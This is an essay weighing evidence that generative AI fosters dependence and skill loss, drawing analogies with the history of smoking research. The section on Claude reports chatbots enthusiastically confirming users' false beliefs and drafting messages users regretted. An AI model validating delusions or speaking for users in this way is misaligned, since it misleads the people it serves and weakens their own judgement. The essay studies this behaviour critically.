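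Economists measure attachment to a product by asking how much money people would want in return for giving it up. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports the answers of representative samples of American adults who were asked to imagine losing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar tools for a month. The average amount rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median rose from $3.40 to $11.40, so half of the respondents in 2026 would have accepted $11.40 or less. The average was eleven times the median because a small group would want a great deal.

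The question does not show why people would want the money. The translator might ask for $1,000 because she would lose $1,000 of work, and a lonely man might ask for the same sum because he could not bear the evenings without AI. Health economists had the same problem with the price of cigarettes. The rise between the two surveys is also ambiguous, because people may have become more attached or the tools may have improved.

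### Trials lasting a few weeks

Finding out whether attachment grows with use requires following the same people over time. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. At the end, participants were on average a little less lonely but spent less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so these changes might have happened without it.

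The participants who used ChatGPT most reported becoming more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have used it more because they had more time to fill. In a separate analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that emotional content was rare even for most heavy users of voice mode. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, it held steady or declined for most of the heavy users and increased for a minority. Smoking is different, because relatively few people smoke lightly for years.

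Kirk and colleagues could say more about causes because they controlled how warm the chatbot was. They adjusted its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it produces text. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one of five settings, ranging from a cold, formal model to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

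In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially those with warm versions, who also became more interested in future AI companionship. Addiction researchers would recognise this pattern, because they distinguish liking something from wanting it. An addict may keep wanting a drug while enjoying it less and less.

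For 23% of the participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Most of that figure was unrelated to the model's warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm model puts one extra person in 23 into this group, or roughly 25% of people with warm models compared with 21% of people with cold ones. Some participants would have been in the group by chance, because ratings vary from week to week. Sadness also rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The increase in the group's size was larger, at one extra person in 11, for people who had both a warm model and personal topics, which is closer to how people use companion apps.

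The warmest version put people off, and a moderately warm one produced the most attachment. This is not very reassuring, because the typical commercial model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate setting. Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health after four weeks, though those assigned to emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. The trial can rule out quick harm, but four weeks is too short to rule out slow harm, just as it would be too short for smokers to develop lung cancer.

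A few minutes with a chatbot can be enough to change what people want next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them one or the other at random for a five-minute chat. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations moved people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. (That study also had 981 participants and the same three kinds of topic as Phang and colleagues' trial, so it is probably the same trial and not independent confirmation.)

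A growing preference can still be harmless. Someone who is talked into a swim and enjoys it also becomes more willing to go again. The other half of the finding, that people moved away from humans, is more worrying, because when someone stops confiding in her friends, they may eventually stop confiding in her.

People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. But 60% of a comparison group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so part of the high rate may reflect a willingness to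 say yes in a survey. Over those weeks, the advice improved people's well-being no more than the chat about hobbies did. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people mostly ignored moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Chatbots can also do some good. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found in an experiment that five-minute chats improved people's mood more than journaling did. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app built to support students' well-being and found that it reduced loneliness and increased their sense of belonging, though both effects were tiny. Because the app was designed for that purpose, the results are weak evidence about general chatbots that people drift into using as confidants.

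### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Some psychologists have begun to publish questionnaires that measure addiction to chatbots, and others think they should stop. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) point out that at least four such scales appeared in 2024, with criteria borrowed from research on drugs and video games. They argue that a person is addicted only if the behaviour causes real harm, such as serious distress or an inability to work or look after oneself, and that there is little evidence of this among chatbot users. New technologies have regularly set off alarms about addiction. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues prefer terms such as "problematic use" and would look directly at what goes wrong in people's lives.

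The borrowed criteria are flawed because they would class the translator as an addict when she has found a good tool, learned what else it can do and has deadlines to meet. She thinks about the chatbot often (salience), uses it more than she did last year (tolerance), is irritable when it breaks down (withdrawal), and once tried to work without it but gave up after two days (relapse). She would give much the same answers about electricity. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which proposes a way of measuring problematic use of generative AI, is open to this objection because it cites tolerance and withdrawal among the symptoms.

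Even *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that AI addiction is an overlooked risk, adopts a stricter definition of addiction than that. The person must repeatedly fail to control the behaviour and must continue despite significant harm. The translator meets neither condition. *Brainrot* also describes a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps. Features of the AI affected users' addiction scores but had no significant effect on their well-being, which suggests that the scores may partly measure enthusiasm.

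The critics are right about the questionnaires. Their point about missing evidence is weaker, because ChatGPT has been available only since November 2022 and few researchers have looked for lasting damage. American health authorities did not officially describe cigarettes as addictive until 1988. The argument from usefulness applies much better to the translator than to someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning and is too tired to work the next day.

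People can also be unhappy relying on something useful. An accountant might use AI every day because her colleagues do and her employer now expects their speed, yet prefer an office where nobody used it because she liked working through the figures herself. She might even regret what her job has become. A patch or a support group would not help her, because she has no craving to overcome. She would need a different employer or an agreement among employers.

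### Attempts to cut down, and the wish for limits

Some users say they cannot stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected 334 posts from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types of addiction, in which people escaped into role-play, treated the chatbot as a companion, or asked one question after another without being able to stop. Some cases involved sexual content. In all three types, the chatbot gave people exactly what they wanted for almost no effort. People had tried various ways to recover, and which ones seemed to help depended on the type of addiction.

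These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because people who use chatbots without trouble have no reason to post on a forum about addiction. For smokers, there are national figures, which show that most have tried to quit.

There is even less evidence that users want limits. When users complain about chatbot limits, they mostly want companies to raise the caps on messages. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) developed a good way to test whether social media users want limits. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them to spend less time on apps such as Facebook and Instagram for about three weeks. These people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if past use creates a habit.

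Other participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use, but no payment for cutting down. Such a limit serves the same purpose as a smoker's bet that she will quit. Many participants set limits, and the group cut its use by about 16% on average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that people would spend 31% less time on social media if they had no self-control problems.

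Offering people a free way to limit their chatbot use could also distinguish the translator from the person who is awake at three in the morning. The translator would ignore the offer, or she might block the chatbot in the evening and leave it on during working hours. If large numbers of people set limits on companionship but not on work, their behaviour would show the difference between attachment and reliance without depending on the wording of a questionnaire. The trials by Phang, Kirk and their colleagues could not show whether anyone wanted to use a chatbot less, because participants were paid to use one regularly.

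### Starting young

Unlike most smokers, nearly all adults who use chatbots today started as adults, because the products are so new. This will change as teenage users grow up. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, although that figure includes many who tried it once out of curiosity.

It is too early to know whether these teenagers will find it hard to stop. Researchers could adapt a question from the smoking surveys and ask sixteen-year-olds how much they expect to confide in chatbots in five years, then ask them at twenty-one how much they actually do. High school smokers were badly wrong about how much they would smoke. If teenage chatbot users are equally wrong, it will be hard to argue that they knew what they were taking on.

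### What people regret after talking to Claude

The most detailed evidence on regret comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer website. They used software to read and summarise the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

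Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really believe jobs matter more, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

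By Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill counts only if the skill mattered for seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. This excludes a sailor who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Similarly, the tenant is not worse off because she has forgotten how to write to the housing office, but she is worse off if the chatbot's letter gives up a point she cared about.

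A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, using a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. An AI that fails to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and one that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a generous standard for a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

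Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of something, the AI enthusiastically gave it, and the user built on the answer. The AI less often invented something outright.

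At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. So people who rely on AI for technical work are mostly not at risk here. In the transcripts, a small group also consulted Claude compulsively, worried about message limits and kept coming back after saying they would manage alone. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals.

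Some transcripts showed actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it almost immediately because it did not sound like them. These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

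Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In the finding that comes closest to smoking, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for beliefs, values and actions, and across subjects. Ratings were still above average where users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values or taken over a judgement that was not their own.

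This resembles a smoker who enjoys the cigarette and later regrets the habit, but the low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers identified distorted actions partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings. They would not have counted a user who sent an equally unsuitable message but was pleased with it. The high ratings do not have this problem, but they come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a more cautious answer.

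The users who adopted false beliefs are the more troubling group, because most of them never expressed regret. A smoker eventually hears about lung cancer or notices that he is short of breath on the stairs. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that his colleagues are spying on him, he gets no such warning, because everything he sees now seems to confirm it. The absence of regret is therefore almost no evidence that these users were unharmed.

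The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before the sharpest rise. But the share kept rising gradually for months, which does not suggest that a new model was the only cause. People were also talking to Claude more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate rose within those subjects too.

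Other explanations concern the users. They may have become more willing to disclose personal troubles as they got used to Claude. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if nothing else changes. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and could not do so from their data.

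If users reward disempowering answers, training on users' preferences might teach a model to give more of them. Developers commonly train a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which of several answers people would favour, and use its scores to improve the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to settle a moral question for the user, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of candidates, up to all 32. If it tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share of its picks should have risen as the sets grew.

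The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The preference model did not favor these replies, as users apparently did, but it did not discourage them either. The AI system that judged which replies were disempowering sometimes classified near-identical ones differently, which could have hidden a modest effect. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad answers, so the experiment cannot show what training does to ordinary conversations.

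## Proving damage that users do not feel

People often object to the tobacco comparison on the grounds that AI does no physical damage. Surgeons could find a tumour in a smoker's chest, but no doctor has found a disease caused by letting a chatbot write one's letters. That difference is real, but people who raise it also tend to assume that smokers knew from their own bodies what cigarettes were doing to them, and mostly they didn't. They noticed a cough or shortness of breath, but nobody feels a lung cell turn cancerous. They couldn't learn much from watching their friends either. Leaving other causes of death aside, about 16% of British men who never gave up smoking could expect to die of lung cancer by age 75, so most of the smokers a man knew never got the disease.

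Similarly, the tenant cannot tell from her good letters whether she could still write one herself. Researchers had to compare large groups of people to find out what cigarettes did, and persuading other scientists took years.

### How researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. It became six times as common among British men over 45 between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report on smoking. Many doctors thought at first that they had become better at diagnosing it. The pathologist Ernest Kennaway suspected cigarettes, but he relied on statistical correlations, which few doctors then accepted as explanations. German researchers had compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer in 1939 and 1943. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*,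 a review of the evidence, notes that English-speaking scientists rarely cited their work until much later.

In 1950 the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study of lung cancer. In this design, researchers compare the pasts of people who already have a disease with those of people who don't. Doll and Hill suspected tarmac or car fumes rather than cigarettes, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients, most of them in London hospitals, and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses.

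Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the men with cancer and 622 to 27 among the others, or about 14 times higher for the men with cancer. This figure depends on only 29 non-smokers, because about 80% of British men smoked in 1950, as Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. The amount the men smoked was better evidence. Among those with lung cancer, 26% had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, about twice the share among the others.

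The interviewers might have pressed harder about smoking when they believed a patient had lung cancer. Doll and Hill could check this because some patients turned out to have been misdiagnosed. The interviewers had believed these patients had lung cancer, yet the patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

A patient's memory can also be unreliable, so Doll and Hill next recorded smoking habits before disease appeared. In late 1951 they wrote to Britain's doctors to ask how much they smoked, then tracked their deaths. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports 40,701 participants and fifty years of follow-up. By 1956, the recorded annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smoking men, 0.47 among men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 0.86 at 15 to 24, and 1.66 at 25 or more. The heaviest smokers' rate was about 24 times that of non-smokers,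 but even in this group more than 998 out of 1,000 men did not die of lung cancer in a given year. A family doctor with a few hundred smokers on his list might go years without noticing anything.

The risk also depended on whether and when people stopped smoking. In later British data, men who kept smoking had a 16% chance of dying of lung cancer by 75. The chance was about 6% for men who gave up at 50 and about 2% for those who gave up at 30.

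### Fisher's objection and the 1964 report

Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics, was not convinced. He had taught scientists to assign treatments at random, so that the groups they compared would otherwise differ only by chance, but nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. Fisher suggested that a gene might make some people both more likely to enjoy smoking and more likely to get lung cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not reduce their risk. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did, so genes probably had some influence on who smoked. Fisher was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his argument was reasonable and needed an answer.

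In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how common a gene would have to be among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer if smoking were harmless. If smokers got the disease nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and more than nine times if people without the gene sometimes got the disease too. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. The heaviest smokers in Doll and Hill's study had 24 times the risk of non-smokers, so if 4% of non-smokers carried the gene, about 96% of these smokers would have to. The gene would also have to become steadily more common with each extra packet smoked a day.

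No one had found a gene remotely like this. Such a gene could not have explained why lung cancer became so much more common within two generations, because genes do not spread through a population that fast. British doctors also gave up smoking in large numbers, and lung cancer deaths in the whole profession fell relative to those of other British men. Fisher's supporters could argue that people who managed to quit had different genes from people who didn't, but that would not explain the fall, because the profession included both groups. Later researchers studied pairs of identical twins in which only one twin smoked, and found that the smoker usually died first.

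The US Surgeon General's 1964 report used five criteria to judge whether a statistical association was good enough evidence of a cause. Researchers should find the association repeatedly, with different methods and in different populations (consistency). It should be large (strength). The suspected cause should come before the disease (temporal relationship), and the disease should occur mainly where the suspected cause is present (specificity). The explanation should also fit what else is known about the disease (coherence). The link between smoking and lung cancer did well on four of these. Average male smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. Specificity was weaker, because smokers also died more often of many other diseases. The report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the more limited data on women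 pointed the same way.

### Learning less with AI

Researchers could never have assigned people to smoke for thirty years, but they can assign people to use a chatbot for half an hour. Several teams have assigned AI use at random, which answers Fisher's kind of objection. These trials rarely last long, though, and most study people learning something new. They can show that someone learned less with AI, which is different from losing a skill she already had.

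Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, some practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, while others also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT (PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up). The students with the chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it than students who had never had it. A third group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and most of the harm disappeared. The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would have lasted a year or closed after a week of ordinary teaching.

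Adults at work show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and in a quiz immediately afterwards it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15% than 17%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to understand the library to fix them.

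Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers let it do everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, nearly as high as the average for people without AI. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, people worked on twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without help. The group that had started with GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison was unfair because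 the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could use the AI to reach three. When the researchers repeated the experiment and tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

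All of this happened within about 15 minutes. People who had been typing "answer?" into a sidebar had practised less, and some may have been annoyed when the sidebar disappeared. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

In another trial, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI. All then took a test without it, and those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on average than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

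The trials' results may differ because people used the AI differently. Contractor and Reyes' students mostly asked for explanations, and only 9% of those who used AI relied on it mainly to do the work. In the second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time, so they could spend any time AI saved them on writing on reading instead, whereas a student at home can stop working after finishing early.

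Studies of what students do at home have to do without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and did not change detectably among ten-year-olds. There was no such divergence when students worked under supervision.

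The students also seemed to remember less. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. If 70% of students had previously got a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 64%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI to answer. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would push the two results in opposite directions. But Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the students who took the tests were not the same group whose study time had fallen. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

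The most widely reported brain study is much smaller. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025) recorded electrical activity in 54 people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of its members could not accurately quote from an essay they had just finished. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which the researchers switched their tools.

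*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this experiment as a sign that AI gradually discourages people from writing for themselves. But a brain that is doing less work will show less activity, whether or not it is damaged. To show damage, researchers would have to find that the difference persists when people write alone again, and 18 people are too few to settle that. The essay also claims, without a source, that the brains of London taxi drivers shrink within months when they switch to satellite navigation. There is still no good evidence that chatbots physically harm the brain.

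### Why users may not notice

Someone who uses AI sees the quality of the finished work, which may improve while her own ability declines. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured this with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Speed with the AI had overstated how well the first group could solve puzzles alone, while those who never asked improved slightly between the second round and the last. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, since people chose whether to ask. But even if AI caused none of the difference, the askers' speed with it would still have overstated their ability.

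*The Comfort Trap* uses a simple model of slow decline. Each day a person loses a fraction *d* of her skill by delegating and regains a fraction *g* of what is missing by practising. Her skill settles where the two cancel out, at *g* / (*g* + *d*) of its peak. With the essay's figures of 3% for delegation and 1% for practice, that is 0.01 / 0.04, or a quarter. In this model, a small imbalance can add up, but these rates are far too fast for the loss to go unnoticed. She would lose almost a fifth of her skill in the first week, which she would surely notice. If people do lose skills without noticing, they must lose them much more slowly, so researchers would need to follow them for much longer.

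Some people do notice the damage. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers with AI reported that they had learned less, and a few said they had been lazy. But they had just taken a difficult quiz, and the tenant never has to take one.

### Losing a skill one already has

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use an AI system that draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*,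 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details.

Once the centres had the system, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so the doctors were not saving it for difficult cases. But the patients before and after its arrival were different people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists criticisms of this comparison. The two groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although both should fall if doctors are getting worse at seeing them.

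*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven relatively inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI, and 36.3% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate was significantly lower at the end than at the beginning.

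The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting loss. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a permanent drop as large as the Polish one, although the two teams counted different kinds of growth. But both findings can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and perhaps they paid less attention on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so they may have recovered. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the final phase.

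Training with AI may even improve a doctor's later work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better afterwards, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

By the standards of the 1964 committee, the evidence on AI and skill is strongest on temporal relationship, since researchers decide when people get the AI and when they lose it. The evidence is also coherent, because it fits what we already know about people learning by practising. But the effects are small compared with those of smoking, and the results are not consistent. No one has yet established what happens to the same people after years of heavy chatbot use and after they stop, as the British doctors' data did for cigarettes.

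### How many people a study needs

Small effects are hard to detect. Suppose researchers want to know whether a year of using chatbots makes people worse at reading official letters. They give everyone a letter and no AI. In the group that went without chatbots, 20% misread it, and among the users 24% do. To tell this difference from chance, the researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

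people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the study's power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1824) / 0.0016, or about 1,680 people.

If the error rate rose from 1% to 10% instead, a tenfold increase like the one for lung cancer among average smokers, about 97 people in each group would be enough.

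| Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 97 |
| 20% | 24% | 1,680 |
| 21% | 24% | 3,040 |

The last row shows what happens if a quarter of the people assigned to go without AI secretly use it. Their error rate rises by one point, the difference shrinks from four points to three, and the study has to be nearly twice as large. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the programmers in the group without AI used it despite being told not to. Those studies took a morning at most, and a year-long trial would give people many more opportunities.

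Published studies are often smaller than this. The Norwegian team planned its trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of patients with a polyp. By the same formula, that takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase. The team planned for 688 per phase by experienced doctors and the same number by inexperienced ones, which is enough only if the two groups are combined. They report no significant change among the inexperienced doctors, but that group did 476 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

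A small effect may still matter. If 10 million people used chatbots for their letters, an increase from 20% to 24% would mean 400,000 more people who could not understand a letter on their own. Researchers could study fewer people if each person read many letters, because luck would then affect the scores less.

Researchers studying dependence on AI cannot easily use Doll and Hill's first method, the case-control study, which starts with patients in hospital. Lung cancer kills so few people in any one year that following smokers takes tens of thousands of participants, and starting with patients avoids this. But people who can no longer read official letters do not go to hospital for it, so researchers need some way of diagnosing the loss before they can look for its cause.

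### When losing a skill means losing power

A diagnosis would also have to distinguish harmful losses from harmless ones. Sailors who use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still decide where to sail, and they arrive more safely than earlier sailors did, but they now depend on the satellites. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the Global Positioning System (GPS). A fishing crew has much less reason to worry about such an attack, so losing the skill can weaken a navy without mattering to the crew.

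The lost skills that matter most are those that people need to check a machine's work or to manage without it. Losing neat handwriting would be less serious, even if a trial could prove the loss beyond doubt. Satellite navigation is easy to check, because a sailor who expects a harbour and sees cliffs knows that something has gone wrong. But the tenant would have to understand the letter to notice that the chatbot's reply gave up her right to a repair. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code.

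People can also lose influence without losing any skill, as the tenant's neighbour did when the housing office automated, and even a perfect reading test would not detect that loss.

### No society without AI to compare

The neighbour's case is also a problem for research methods. Doll and Hill could learn about smoking because some men in the same city did not smoke, and those men's lungs mostly stayed healthy. When a housing office replaces its clerks with AI, everyone who rents from it is affected, whether or not they use AI, so researchers have no unaffected group among its tenants to compare them with.

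Suppose that 30 out of every 100 tenant complaints led the office to reverse a decision before the change, and only 10 do now, whether or not the tenant uses a chatbot. A researcher who compared tenants who use chatbots with those who don't would find no difference and might conclude that AI had done no harm. It would be better to compare the office with one in another city that still employs clerks. If reversals there fell from 30 to 25 over the same period, perhaps because of a new housing law, then something other than AI probably accounts for 5 of the first office's 20 lost reversals, and automation may account for the other 15.

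Comparing cities that automate with cities that don't works only while some have not automated, and only if the two groups are otherwise similar. A city might automate because it is short of money, and a city short of money may turn down more complaints anyway. The comparison is much weaker between countries, because there are fewer than 200 of them, they differ in many ways, and those that use little AI still buy goods, watch films and borrow money from those that use a lot. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, there may eventually be no unaffected society left. The best remaining comparison would then be with the past, and much else will have changed since then.

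Researchers will therefore need several imperfect measures in place of a diagnosis. For individuals, the simplest is to test the same people about once a year, without AI, on the tasks they have handed over to it. If someone does badly, researchers can retest her after a week of practice to see whether the skill has come back and was only rusty. They could also hide mistakes in an AI's drafts and count how many she catches, which comes closer to measuring whether she is still in charge of what she signs.

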